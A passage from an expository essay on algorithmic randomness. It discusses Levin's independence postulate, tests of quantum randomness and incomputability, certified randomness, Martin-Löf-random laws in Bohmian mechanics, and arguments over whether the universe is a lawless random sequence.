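A program that uses coin tosses could produce compressible strings much more often than that, but it is still very unlikely to output one without a good model. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that, for an m-bit program with a supply of coin tosses, the probability that the output has no good model of complexity up to m + d is at most 2^-d, apart from terms of order log2(n). For a 1,000-bit program, the probability that the output needs a model of more than 2,000 bits is at most about 2^-1,000.

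Strings without simple good models contain information about Omega, the halting probability. Suppose a program lists all the strings of complexity up to k, where k is the complexity of x, in the order it finds them. If many strings are still to come when x appears, a large block of the list around x is a simple set in which x is typical. If x appears near the end, anyone who has x can run the program until x appears to learn roughly how many strings there are in total. The leading bits of this total contain the same information as the leading bits of Omega. So if x has no good model of complexity up to α, it contains about α bits of information about Omega.

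Random processes rarely produce such information. Suppose that access to a fixed string w, such as the opening of Omega, shortens the shortest program for x by d bits. Then a random program that can read w is about 2^d times more likely to output x than one that cannot. The output probabilities of the program that can read w add up to at most 1, so the probability that a random program that cannot read w outputs any such string is at most about 2^-d.

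A short program that halts on every input cannot turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one, but one that halts only on some inputs can. For example, the shortest program for u is incompressible and therefore stochastic, and running it gives u. However, the chance of producing that program by tossing coins is only about 2^-300,000.

### Levin's independence postulate

These theorems do not show that strings without good models are absent from nature, because nature may not work like a program supplied with coin tosses. The *independence postulate* of Leonid Levin fills this gap. It uses the *mutual information* of two strings,

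I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, considers a sequence X that a mathematical statement of n bits defines, and a sequence Y that someone can locate in the physical world by following k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. The postulate is that

I(X : Y) < n + k + c

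for some small constant c. The two sequences can be far longer than n + k bits. For example, the true statements of arithmetic up to some length have a short definition, and a library of all mathematical publications has a short address. By the postulate, the library contains very little information about which statements are true, beyond what a short program could supply.

Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, calls the case in which X and Y are the same sequence a "finitary Church's thesis". Church's thesis holds that a program can compute any sequence that a definite procedure can produce. It does not restrict finite strings, since a program can simply contain the string. Levin's version does, because it implies that any string with a short mathematical definition and a short physical address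 also has a short program. The first million digits of π have all three. Shen's string u has a definition of a few lines, but its shortest program has about 300,000 bits, so if the postulate is true, nobody can find u without instructions of about that length.

The opening bits of Omega are another example, since they have a short definition but no short program. Epstein (2023), in *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics*, concludes that a long enough opening stretch of Omega cannot exist in nature, because its address would have to be nearly as long as the stretch itself. Epstein sets the limit for physical addresses at about a thousand bits. The observable universe is 8.8 × 10^26 metres across and a transistor about 2 × 10^-9 metres, so about 355 bits are enough to specify any location to within the width of a transistor.

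The postulate also rules out the other strings without good models, since all of them contain information about Omega. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, calls them purely mathematical constructions. If the postulate is right, every long record that people can find in nature has a simple good model in Kolmogorov's sense.

This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the model may be no use to a scientist. It can be just a large block from the list of all strings of a certain complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen had hoped that the best model of an old, scratched recording would contain the music and leave the scratches as noise. They found instead that when a good model has to be complex, its information usually comes from Omega, so two different recordings can lead to the same model. Epstein adds that a class of models that fits every physical string cannot be falsified.

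Statisticians therefore restrict the models they consider, and strings without a good model in a restricted class are easy to make. If they allow only models that predict each bit from a fixed number of earlier bits, Champernowne's sequence looks like coin tosses in the long run, although it is computable. Vereshchagin and Shen give another example, in which each model is the set of strings that differ from a central string in at most a certain number of places. Such models suit messages sent through a noisy channel. A typical codeword of an error-correcting code has no good model of this kind that is much simpler than the codeword itself, because anyone who knew the centre of a small set containing the codeword could use the code to recover the codeword.

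### What supports the postulate and what could count against it

The main support comes from theorems showing that processing a string cannot add much information about a fixed target. If a program turns x into f(x), then f(x) contains no more information about y than x does, apart from a constant that depends on the program. Random processing can add m bits of information only with a probability of about 2^-m. As Levin wrote in 1984, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime". However, the theorems fail for Kolmogorov's original definition of information, even when the program only cuts off half of the string. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) gives proofs for Levin's version, which also covers infinite sequences.

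Levin then argues by induction. Scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and the simpler ones have so far been either computable or random. Neither kind can create information about a mathematical target, so no combination of them can. A physical source of such information would need a new kind of elementary process that simpler ones could not explain. Levin admits that nobody can rule this out. He compares the postulate to the principle that no machine can generate power from uniform heat, which is also unprovable but is supported by proven arguments.

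The simplest objection is that a coin could produce the first thousand bits of Omega by luck. Epstein replies that the chance is negligible for any one event, and that finding the lucky one among many events takes a long address. For example, suppose that each of the 2^32 IPv4 internet addresses holds a random sequence. The chance that at least one of them contains 100 bits of information about Omega is at most about 2^-68.

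Epstein sees a more serious conflict between the postulate and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch. If a laboratory measures the spins of m electrons, the record in one branch is the first m bits of Omega, and the laboratory has a short address. He argues that nobody can dismiss this branch as too improbable, because it exists. But observers in other equally rare branches would see every spin point up, or see a broken vase reassemble itself. Many worlds therefore conflicts with the postulate only as much as it does with any other statistical law, and believers in many worlds already need a reason to ignore such branches.

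Epstein also finds a conflict with constructor theory, in which the physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto express all laws as statements about which transformations are possible. No known law forbids a machine that writes a long stretch of Omega, so the task counts as possible. However, the machine would have to contain the bits already, and the postulate concerns how anyone could obtain such a machine, which is a separate question. The conflict therefore seems weaker than Epstein suggests.

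Mathematical insight would be a better counterexample to the postulate. Kurt Gödel thought mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms, in a way no machine could imitate, until they could answer every clearly posed yes-or-no question. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin proves that any consistent set of answers to all n-bit questions about arithmetic contains nearly n bits of information about the first digits of a number like Omega. If mathematicians could reach such a set for large n, the postulate would be false. Solving famous problems from accepted axioms is not evidence that they can, since a program can also find those proofs by searching.

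We could recognise a natural source of information about Omega if it correctly predicted which programs halt, including some that run for a very long time. A record that merely lacked a good model would be much harder to recognise. Vereshchagin and Shen cite a proof that no program can find even roughly how complex a model must be to fit a given string well, even if it is also given the string's complexity. However many models have failed, a program that is still running might print a good one. Until someone found a short program for the record, it would also look like coin tosses, so a fair coin would seem to be a good model.

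## Quantum measurements as a source of random bits

A tossed coin is unpredictable only because nobody measures its motion closely enough. Quantum measurements are better candidate sources of a random sequence because, in the standard version of quantum theory, no further information about a particle would improve predictions of the result.

A simple example uses photons, the smallest units of light. Each photon has a polarisation, a direction at right angles to its path. Some crystals send vertically polarised photons along one path and horizontally polarised photons along a second. A photon polarised at an angle θ to the vertical takes the first path with probability cos²θ. This is a case of the *Born rule*, the general formula for quantum probabilities. At 0° the photon always takes the first path, at 30° it does so three times in four, and at 45° half the time. Recording 1 for the first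 path and 0 for the second turns a stream of photons at 45° into a sequence of bits.

The rule does not determine any of these bits, but it predicts the frequency of ones very accurately. In a billion measurements at 45°, the number of ones is within 50,000 of half a billion with a probability above 99.8 percent. At 30° a program can use the rule to shorten the record to about 0.81 bits per measurement, and at 0° to almost nothing. The rule, a single short formula, therefore gives a good model, in Kolmogorov's sense, for every angle, and the bits that remain after a program has used it are incompressible.

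If the outcomes at 45° are independent and fair, an infinite sequence of them is Martin-Löf random with probability 1. In 2008, Calude and Svozil argued for a conclusion that holds with certainty, not just with probability 1, but is otherwise weaker.

### Why no program could reproduce the outcomes

Their argument relies on the *Kochen-Specker theorem*, which Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. The theorem shows that, for systems with three or more possible outcomes, the answers to all yes-or-no questions about a particle cannot be fixed before measurement unless some of them depend on which other questions are measured at the same time.

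Adán Cabello and colleagues found a short proof for systems with four outcomes. They arranged 18 yes-or-no questions in nine measurements of four questions each, with every question in two measurements. Quantum theory requires exactly one "yes" in each measurement, so there must be nine in total. But if each question had a fixed answer, the same in both its measurements, every "yes" would be counted twice and the total would be even.

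Calude and Svozil argue in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* that if a program could produce the outcomes, each outcome would correspond to a definite property that the particle already had. Since the theorem excludes such properties, no program can produce the sequence. The same reasoning applies to any infinite selection of its bits, so a program that never makes a mistake can give only finitely many of them. The same limit holds for Omega but not for the halting sequence.

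The conclusion depends on several assumptions. In their essay on a lawless universe, Calude and colleagues assume that measurement irreversibly changes the quantum state and that experimenters are free to choose what to measure. They exclude the many-worlds interpretation and theories in which hidden values depend on what else is being measured. In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) also explicitly assume that if repeated measurements give a computable sequence, the outcomes were definite beforehand.

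This last assumption is the most doubtful. A fair coin could in principle land heads forever, though with probability zero, even if nothing fixed the tosses in advance. A program can match a series of outcomes without having any connection to what caused them. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) accepts that some unpredictable experiments can produce computable sequences. Even without the assumption, the outcomes are incomputable with probability 1, so it excludes only sequences that together have probability zero.

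Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the outcomes are Martin-Löf random. A random sequence with every bit written twice is just as incomputable, but a gambler can easily beat it. Calude and Svozil also argue that nobody can predict infinitely many bits from the bits before them. But their proof covers only predictors that answer only when given an opening stretch of the actual sequence. It does not cover an ordinary rule such as "repeat the last bit", which correctly predicts every second bit of the doubled sequence. Proving Martin-Löf randomness still requires the Born rule's probabilities, and the conclusion then holds with probability 1.

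### Looking for incomputability in real data

Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, compared bits from quantum devices with bits computed by programs. They used ten strings of 2^32 bits, about 4.3 billion, from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices that send photons at a half-silvered mirror and record which of two detectors each photon reaches. One was Quantis, a commercial product, and the other belonged to a research group in Vienna. The other three sources were the random number generators in the mathematics programs Maple and Mathematica, and the binary digits of π.

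They ran five tests on each string. One checked normality by counting how often each block of up to five bits occurred. Another treated the string as a walk that steps up for each 1 and down for each 0, and measured the distance between its highest and lowest points. These two tests separated the quantum devices from the programs most clearly. The table gives the averages for each source and the values calculated for fair coin tosses.

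| Source | Unevenness of block counts | Range of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantis | 207,200 | 211,300 |
| Vienna | 337,100 | 152,900 |
| Maple | 60,210 | 125,300 |
| Mathematica | 41,870 | 96,450 |
| π | 40,220 | 82,120 |
| Fair coin tosses (calculated) | 21,000 to 52,000, depending on block length | 105,000 |

The differences are real, but they don't demonstrate incomputability, because the programs came close to the figures for fair coin tosses and the quantum devices were further away. A slight bias in the quantum bits is enough to explain this. If 50.0023 percent of the bits were ones, the walk would drift about 200,000 steps over 4.3 billion bits.

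Quantis uses a method devised by John von Neumann to remove bias. It takes the raw bits in pairs, turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1, and discards 00 and 11. If the raw bits are independent, 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever the bias, so the result is balanced. The imbalance that remained suggests that the raw bits were not quite independent.

The test most closely connected with Kolmogorov complexity found no significant difference among the five sources. It checks whether a number n is prime, using bits from the string to pick smaller numbers to test it with. If n is not prime, at least half of the numbers below it can show this. Chaitin and the mathematician Jacob Schwartz proved that if the picks come from a long enough incompressible string, the verdict is certain instead of very probable. Calude and colleagues ran the test on all 246,683 Carmichael numbers below 10^16, which are not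 prime but pass a simpler test for primes.

Another weakness of the half-silvered mirror is that it gives only two possible outcomes, so the Kochen-Specker theorem does not apply to it. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, therefore tested a superconducting circuit with three energy levels. They compared 80 strings of 2^26 bits from the circuit with 80 from each of five computable sources. They found no strong advantage for the quantum bits, which were again less evenly distributed, and attributed this to imperfections in the experiment.

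Agüero Trejo and colleagues generated 100 billion random numbers with an improved version of this circuit and report showing incomputability experimentally. But they also explain why no statistical test can establish it. Changing finitely many bits never makes a computable sequence incomputable, or the reverse, so every finite string begins both computable and incomputable sequences. Tests can reveal a faulty device, and passing them gives some support to the physical assumptions, but the case for incomputability still depends on those assumptions.

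### What certified randomness certifies

Other experiments test the process that produces the bits rather than the bits themselves. The most demanding kind uses two devices that cannot communicate. In each round, each device receives a randomly chosen input, 0 or 1, and must output 0 or 1. The devices win the round if their outputs match, except when both inputs are 1, when the outputs must differ.

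If the answers are fixed in advance, the devices cannot win in all four cases. Suppose they agree whenever at least one question is 0. Then the first device's answer to 1 equals the second's answer to 0, which equals the first's answer to 0, which equals the second's answer to 1. So they also agree when both questions are 1, which loses that case. They can win at most three of the four cases, or 75 percent. Devices that share *entangled* particles, whose measurement outcomes are linked in a way that only quantum theory allows, can win about 85.4 percent. This is a version of John Bell's theorem of 1964.

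Devices that win more than 75 percent of the time must therefore be giving answers that were not all fixed beforehand. Winning this often also limits how well anyone can predict the answers. If the devices win 80 percent of the time and quantum theory is correct, nobody can guess one device's answer with a probability above 87.4 percent, so each answer contains at least 0.19 bits of randomness. In 2010, Stefano Pironio and colleagues used this method to certify 42 new random bits. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) reports that later experiments with photons have gained hundreds of millions of bits. They need fewer random questions because they test the devices only in occasional rounds, chosen at random.

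A certificate of this kind holds however the devices work, even if their manufacturer is dishonest. It does require that the devices cannot exchange messages during a round, that quantum theory is correct, and that the questions are unpredictable to the devices. Choosing such questions already takes random bits, and *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) explains that these experiments expand a small supply of randomness into a larger one. Other protocols can make nearly perfect random bits from questions that are only partly unpredictable. No protocol would work if the questions and the devices' answers had all been completely fixed in advance.

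In 2025, Minzhao Liu, Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had certified 71,313 bits of randomness from a single quantum computer. They used a short random seed to choose complicated quantum programs and sent them over the internet to a 56-qubit machine built by Quantinuum, which had to reply quickly with measurement results. Supercomputers with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second then checked whether the replies fitted the quantum predictions. A server without a working quantum computer could not have simulated the programs in time, so good replies had to come from real measurements. The certification assumes that nobody has a much faster way to simulate such programs, and it covers only some kinds of cheating.

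Certifying the process matters when people have to rely on random numbers from someone else. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes a public service that would broadcast random bits after a group of independent checkers confirmed them, so users would not have to trust its operator.

A certificate also gives a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the output that holds with high probability. If nobody can guess the output with probability above 2^-k, the chance that it has a program shorter than k - b bits is below 2^-b, because there are fewer than 2^(k-b) such programs. With 71,313 certified bits, the chance of a program shorter than 71,213 bits is below 2^-100, apart from the risk that the certificate is wrong.

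### Evidence for true randomness

Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, argue that a person limited to ordinary computers could not confirm that quantum outcomes are random, even with the complete infinite record. A program that reports that a sequence is Martin-Löf random has read only finitely many of its bits by then. It would give the same report if all the remaining bits were zeros, but that sequence is not random, because a program can generate it.

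Barrett and Huttegger also consider a subtler alternative to true randomness, in which a rival law of nature makes quantum measurements always produce a sequence that is random by Schnorr's definition but not by Martin-Löf's. Schnorr's definition uses only those Martin-Löf tests whose regions have probabilities that a program can compute. Fair coin tosses have probability zero of producing a sequence that passes all of these tests but fails another Martin-Löf test. Outcomes under the rival law would not be truly independent, but no program could tell them from a Martin-Löf random sequence. Barrett and Huttegger conclude that anyone who takes the rival law seriously can have no empirical evidence that quantum outcomes are truly random.

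The proof rules out a program that gives a reliable final verdict, but scientists usually ask which of two laws predicted the data better. If a program could calculate the probability that the rival law gives to each finite string, some of those probabilities would differ from a fair coin's, because a fair coin gives the rival's sequences a total probability of zero. Over a long enough record, one law would then outperform the other by any chosen factor, and the program could work out in advance how many bits would almost certainly be enough for a factor of, say, a million. But these calculations would form one of Schnorr's tests, and the rival's sequences would fail it, although by definition they pass all such tests. So no program can calculate the rival law's probabilities, and this is the only reason the evidence cannot count against it.

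The philosopher Antony Eagle avoids the problem by defining a random event as one that actual predictors cannot forecast better than their theory's probabilities allow. Physicists have plenty of evidence that quantum outcomes are random in this sense. Barrett and Huttegger object that this definition makes randomness depend on the abilities of physicists, whereas quantum theory is a claim about the world.

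### A law about the whole sequence

An ordinary law of chance does not rule out any sequence. If each outcome is independent and has probability one half, an endless series of heads is still possible, and people in such a world would never find evidence for the true law. Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, call these *maverick* worlds. They propose replacing the law with one that requires the whole sequence to be Martin-Löf random, with heads and tails equally frequent in the limit.

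The new law makes maverick worlds physically impossible, so the outcomes in every physically possible world support it in the long run. It also makes laws of chance more like other laws, because it excludes every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test, just as Newton's second law excludes every motion in which force does not equal mass times acceleration. Neither law requires a "degree of possibility" for single events.

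Barrett and Chen see a further advantage of the new law for the philosopher David Lewis's view that laws of chance merely summarise what happens. On that view, a law can give some chance to a history that a different law would have summarised best, which leads to a contradiction. The new law rules out such histories.

This solution works only for infinite histories. Every finite string can begin a Martin-Löf random sequence, so if the world contains only a trillion coin tosses, the new law permits them all to land heads. The infinite sequences it excludes already had a total probability of zero.

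Barrett and Chen themselves raise two other difficulties. First, the outcomes are not fully independent under the new law, because together they must form a random sequence, even though no finite set of them constrains the rest. It is hard to see how a physical process that produces outcomes one at a time could guarantee that the whole sequence is random, so they prefer to think of the law as a constraint on the whole history rather than a description of how each outcome comes about. Second, the law depends on a choice between definitions of randomness, such as Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's, and no computable test can show which one holds in nature. Liu and Meng's sequences, which no computable gambler can beat but which fail a Martin-Löf test, add another candidate definition between these two.

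### Random outcomes in a deterministic theory

Quantum outcomes can also be random in a theory with no chance events. In *Bohmian mechanics*, which the physicist David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and the quantum wave steers its motion. Passing an electron between suitable magnets measures a property called spin, and the result is either "up" or "down". In the simplest case, an electron that starts in the upper half of its wave goes up, and one that starts in the lower half goes down. This does not contradict the Kochen-Specker theorem, because the result also depends on how the experimenter sets up the measurement.

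Bohmian mechanics gives the usual quantum frequencies only if the particles' starting positions are distributed according to the Born rule. Physicists call this requirement the *distribution postulate* and disagree about whether it is a law of nature or advice about what to expect. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, turn it into an exact law. All the particles' positions together form a single point in a space with three dimensions for each particle, and the law requires this point to be Martin-Löf random relative to the Born rule's probabilities. Martin-Löf tests for points use ever smaller regions of this space in place of sets of sequences. Since each coordinate has infinitely many digits, the law excludes some points even in a universe with a finite number of particles.

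They illustrate the idea with an infinite row of electrons whose positions encode a Martin-Löf random sequence. The n-th electron is in the upper half of its wave if the n-th bit is 1, and in the lower half if it is 0. Measuring the vertical spin of each electron in turn then reproduces the sequence. Other spin directions require more precise positions. The first bit puts electron 1 in the upper or lower half of its wave. The next two bits put electron 1 in the left or right part of that half and electron 2 in the upper or lower half of its own wave. The next three refine the positions of electrons 1 and 2 and place electron 3, and so on.

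No arrangement gives random results for every possible series of measurements because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, someone who knew the exact positions could choose a direction for each electron that made every result "up". They therefore restrict the theory to series of measurements that a program can specify, arguing that these include every experiment people could describe and repeat. Their main theorem is that if the starting point is random and the wave is computable, the outcomes of any such series are Martin-Löf random relative to the quantum probabilities. For repeated measurements on identically prepared particles, the frequencies in the limit are then certain to match the Born rule, whereas the ordinary theory gives this match only probability 1. They leave open when this randomness extends to a small part of the universe with a wave of its own.

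An experimenter can't work out how confident to be about the next electron just from a guarantee that the frequency will be one half in the limit. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If she believes that the order of the measurements makes no difference, and is certain of the limiting frequency, she must assign "up" a probability of one half each time. The electron's position already determines the result, but a measurement precise enough to reveal that position would change the wave and therefore the experiment.

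## The claim that the universe is a random sequence without laws

Every finite pattern occurs somewhere in a random sequence, so the regularities that physicists call laws could belong to an ordered stretch of a universe that is random as a whole. Calude and Meyerstein (1999), in *Is the Universe Lawful?*, proposed this as an alternative to the old belief that rules determine the future of the universe uniquely and completely. They called the universe lawless, meaning it has no general ordered structure.

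In their later essay on a lawless universe, Calude and colleagues represent the universe by an infinite sequence of bits, which they admit is crude. A law, in their sense, holds everywhere and forever without exception. They allow for local rules that hold over large but finite stretches, since the first billion bits of a Martin-Löf random sequence could be those of π. On this view, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because a local rule holds in our part of the universe. Calude and colleagues trace the idea to Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman tries to bring mathematical order to chaotic material and only partly succeeds.

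They think nobody is likely to find a formal proof of the hypothesis. Observation cannot settle it with certainty either, because every finite record is the beginning of both random and non-random sequences. They suggest choosing between lawfulness and lawlessness on practical grounds, and recommend lawlessness to "the more realistic and humble minds".

They also argue that because almost all real numbers contain every finite string among their digits, the numbers physicists measure have no order. But laws usually relate one quantity to another. By Kepler's third law, the length of a planet's year, in Earth years, is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, raised to the power 1.5. If the distance were a Martin-Löf random number, the length of the year would be one too, but a program could still compute either number from the other, so it could store both in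 the space of one.

They also appeal to chaos, citing Henri Poincaré's remark that small errors in the starting conditions can grow until prediction is impossible. A simple example is a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles every second and loses its whole part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others up. Someone who knows the state to 20 bits can predict the next state to 19 bits, but she can't predict the state 20 seconds later at all. The law is nevertheless exact, and a program can reproduce a million successive 20-bit readings, or 20 million bits, from about one million bits.

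Calude and colleagues argue that if the universe is a computer running for a finite time, nobody could distinguish the programs expressing its laws from random strings. This is true of the shortest possible programs, which are incompressible because otherwise a shorter program could replace them. Their incompressibility means that the laws contain no redundancy, and a universe that such a program generates is completely lawful.

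### The argument from 10^82 bits

Calude and Svozil offer a more direct argument, which relies on counting. They take 10^82, an upper estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, as the number of bits that observers might check. They call a string of n bits *α-random* if no program shorter than n - αn bits outputs it. The probability that an infinite sequence begins with an α-random string of 10^82 bits is greater than

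1 - 2^(-α·10^82) + 2^(-10^82).

If α is one percent, the difference between this and 1 has at least about 3 × 10^79 zeros after the decimal point. Calude and Svozil conclude that any sequence we choose as a model of our universe begins with such a string, so every pattern anyone can verify in it is spurious, in their sense that it appears in random data. They consider such patterns useful but local. They also expect an observer who kept records for long enough in a random universe to see many accepted laws fail.

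The counting is correct, but a nearly incompressible string can obey an exact law. If we replace every 200th bit in a sequence of 10^82 coin tosses with a copy of the bit before it, a program can shorten the string by half a percent. This is less than the one percent the definition allows, so the string is almost certainly still α-random. Yet the copying rule holds without exception, and a gambler who knows it can double her money at every 200th bit.

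The result also gives no information about the records people have. One percent of 10^82 bits is 10^80 bits, which would take people about 10^58 years to record at the rate IBM estimated in 2011. Everything humanity has ever recorded could be as orderly as 010101..., and the whole string could still be α-random.

The probability in the argument is the share of all sequences that begin in a certain way. It applies to our universe only if each bit was set as though by tossing a fair coin. As *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) points out, algorithmic randomness always depends on a probability measure, and choosing that measure is an assumption. The same calculation would show that a book of a million bits is almost certainly gibberish, which is true of books written by tossing coins but not of books written by people.

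### Why nobody can learn in a coin-toss universe

Calude and Svozil say their study makes the fewest possible extra assumptions about what exists. Treating all sequences as equally probable implies that past order is no guide to the future, so the assumption is less neutral than it seems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer made this precise for methods of learning from data in the *no-free-lunch theorems*, published in the 1990s.

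Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which a person guesses on each of three mornings whether her oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only her experience on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. The table compares two methods in which the first guess is T.

| History | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN |
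|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when she expects the same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Errors when she expects the opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Expecting more of the same and expecting the opposite each make no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. The same is true of the other 126 methods. If all histories are equally probable, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average, and expecting more of the same is no better than expecting the opposite.

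Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Critics replied that equal probabilities define "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, George Boole had noticed the same effect in 1854. If each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, whatever the colours of the others, then drawing some of the balls gives no information about the rest.

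Schurz, who proposed meta-induction, calls people who start from equal probabilities strongly biased, because they are certain in advance that the universe is an uncomputable sequence in which zeros and ones are equally frequent in the limit. Calude and Svozil's probability of almost one follows from the same starting point, so it is not independent evidence that the universe is random.

Wolpert defended equal probabilities by arguing that anyone who thinks the real world favours her method has to justify that belief. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must first justify his own assumption, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole worlds. They accept only the weaker conclusion that any method using data alone fails in some situations where another method succeeds. Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine supports a similar conclusion.

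A method's past success is no evidence that it will work on the next problem either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* by treating each earlier learning problem as one piece of data. If every series of problems is equally probable, solving a thousand problems gives no information about the next one.

A simple model of evolution illustrates the point. An infinite population of creatures includes every way of giving one of 19 responses to each of 19 inputs. Each day brings one input, and only creatures that respond correctly survive. Suppose the correct response is the same number as the input, and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The survivors have responded correctly three times, but if the fourth day brings a new input, only one in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance. Selection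 can prepare creatures for new situations only if the starting population already favours some responses over others.

### Testing the coin hypothesis

Under the coin hypothesis, a given long record is extremely unlikely to compress by much, but many of our records do. Suppose an astronomer lists the position of Mars once a day for ten years, giving three coordinates to 20 bits each, for a total of about 219,000 bits. A program can compute the list from Newton's law of gravity and the masses, starting positions and starting velocities of the Sun and planets, all of which fit into 20,000 bits. The probability that coin tosses would produce a list with a program that short is less than 2^-199,000. This bound holds even though Newton found his law after looking at the planets, because it covers every program of up to 20,000 bits.

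Suppose the first 1,000 bits of a sequence are all zeros, and compare a fair coin with the rule "all zeros". The next ten bits will all be zeros with probability 1/1,024 under the coin and probability 1 under the rule. Each further run of ten zeros therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1,024.

Even a person who first gave the rule one chance in a million would think the rule and the coin about equally probable after 20 zeros. After 1,000 zeros, the odds in favour of the rule would be about 2^980 to 1. Enough zeros would change her mind unless she had first given the rule a probability of exactly zero. A person who is certain of the coin gives probability zero to every rule that produces a single infinite sequence.

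This evidence refutes the coin-toss hypothesis but does not solve Hume's problem, since a rule that later switches to ones fits the record equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a forecaster can predict a long row of zeros without knowing its length, but must know exactly where a switch to ones comes to predict it. Solomonoff's predictor therefore assigns a 1 after n zeros a probability that tends to 0 as n grows.

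The evidence also leaves open a more modest claim, that the laws we know will fail in some distant place or time. Counting sequences does not support this claim, nor does it imply that the universe resembles coin tosses.

### Laws as models inside observers

The order could also come from the observers rather than the universe. A 2018 LessWrong post, *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*, proposes that a law is a model inside an observer that she can reuse in similar situations to predict what she will see. One such model is that a rock falls when someone lets go of it, and a more general one is that falling objects accelerate at 9.81 metres per second squared. On this proposal, predictability and laws are the same thing, and the universe may exist without equations governing it. The author suggested testing the idea on a toy universe of random numbers.

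In a follow-up post, the author generated 1,024 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted them from smallest to largest, and treated that order as time. An observer in the sorted universe can make one reliable prediction, that the next number will be larger. After the author subtracted the steady rise, the remaining fluctuations were much stronger at low frequencies than at high ones, whereas fluctuations in the unsorted numbers were equally strong at every frequency.

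These fluctuations are the sum of many small random gaps between neighbouring numbers, so they form a random walk, as one commenter noticed. Any random walk has a spectrum of roughly this shape.

The order in this universe comes from sorting the numbers. There are 1,024! ways to arrange them, so specifying the original arrangement takes about 8,769 bits. Sorting shortens the description by about that many bits, but restoring the original order adds them back, so sorting saves nothing. Sorting also requires the complete list, so an observer who saw the numbers one at a time could not experience them in sorted order, just as a gambler cannot use a rule that depends on bits she has not yet seen.

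A commenter on the first post asked what "predictable" means. If it means that most of the predictions an observer actually made were correct, then the rule "the next bit is 0" can qualify. An infinite random sequence contains a run of a thousand 0s, and the rule is right throughout that run, but nobody would call it a law. If "predictable" means that her predictions would have been correct had she made many more, the definition risks being circular, because it is hard to explain why they would have been correct without mentioning laws.

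Another commenter objected that even the most chaotic toy universe has a short description, such as "all strings of length n are equally probable", which works as a probabilistic law. A third replied that a short program can produce a random universe in which the inhabitants find no laws, so a universe could have laws that no one inside it can observe.

Champernowne's sequence is computable, although each pattern appears in it as often as in coin tosses. Calude and Svozil hold that no observer could decide in a finite time whether she lived in a universe like this sequence or one like Omega. This is true if deciding means being certain. But an observer who saw a few complete strings from Champernowne's list would notice that each one, read as a binary number, was one more than the last, and this would give her overwhelming evidence for the rule.

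### Observers who live in ordered stretches

The best defence of the random universe, raised in a further comment, is that an infinite random sequence contains every finite string, including a complete record of any finite universe. We may live in one of these ordered stretches. Observers need order in their bodies and memories, so nobody observes a stretch without it. The list of Mars's positions would be extremely improbable at any given place in the sequence, but it must occur somewhere, and astronomers would exist only where it does.

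The hypothesis that we live in an orderly stretch of a random sequence explains why the past was orderly but predicts that the order will end. Even after 1,000 zeros, the next bit has a one-half chance of being 1, and this is true even if observers exist only after such runs. An astronomer who believes that she lives in such a stretch should therefore expect Newton's law to fail tomorrow. If Mars's next position is recorded in 60 bits, the chance that all of them will agree with the law is 2^-60, or about one in 10^18.

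A defender of the claim could reply that she will be alive tomorrow only if enough order continues. But her survival does not depend on the exact position of Mars. Stretches in which her body keeps working and Mars moves at random are about 10^18 times more common than stretches in which Mars also stays on course for one more day. In general, each bit of order that observers do not need halves the number of stretches that have it. Almost all observers in a random sequence would therefore see little more order than they need to exist.

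People, however, keep finding order even where their lives do not depend on it. For example, light from galaxies billions of light years away has the same pattern of hydrogen lines as light from hydrogen in a laboratory, once astronomers allow for the expansion of the universe.

Physicists know this difficulty from Ludwig Boltzmann's work. The laws that govern single molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time, but the *entropy* of an isolated system, a measure of its disorder, almost always increases. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) recounts Boltzmann's suggestion that the observable universe began as a chance fluctuation from a state of higher entropy. Small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so an observer who arose in one should expect to find herself in the smallest fluctuation that can contain her.

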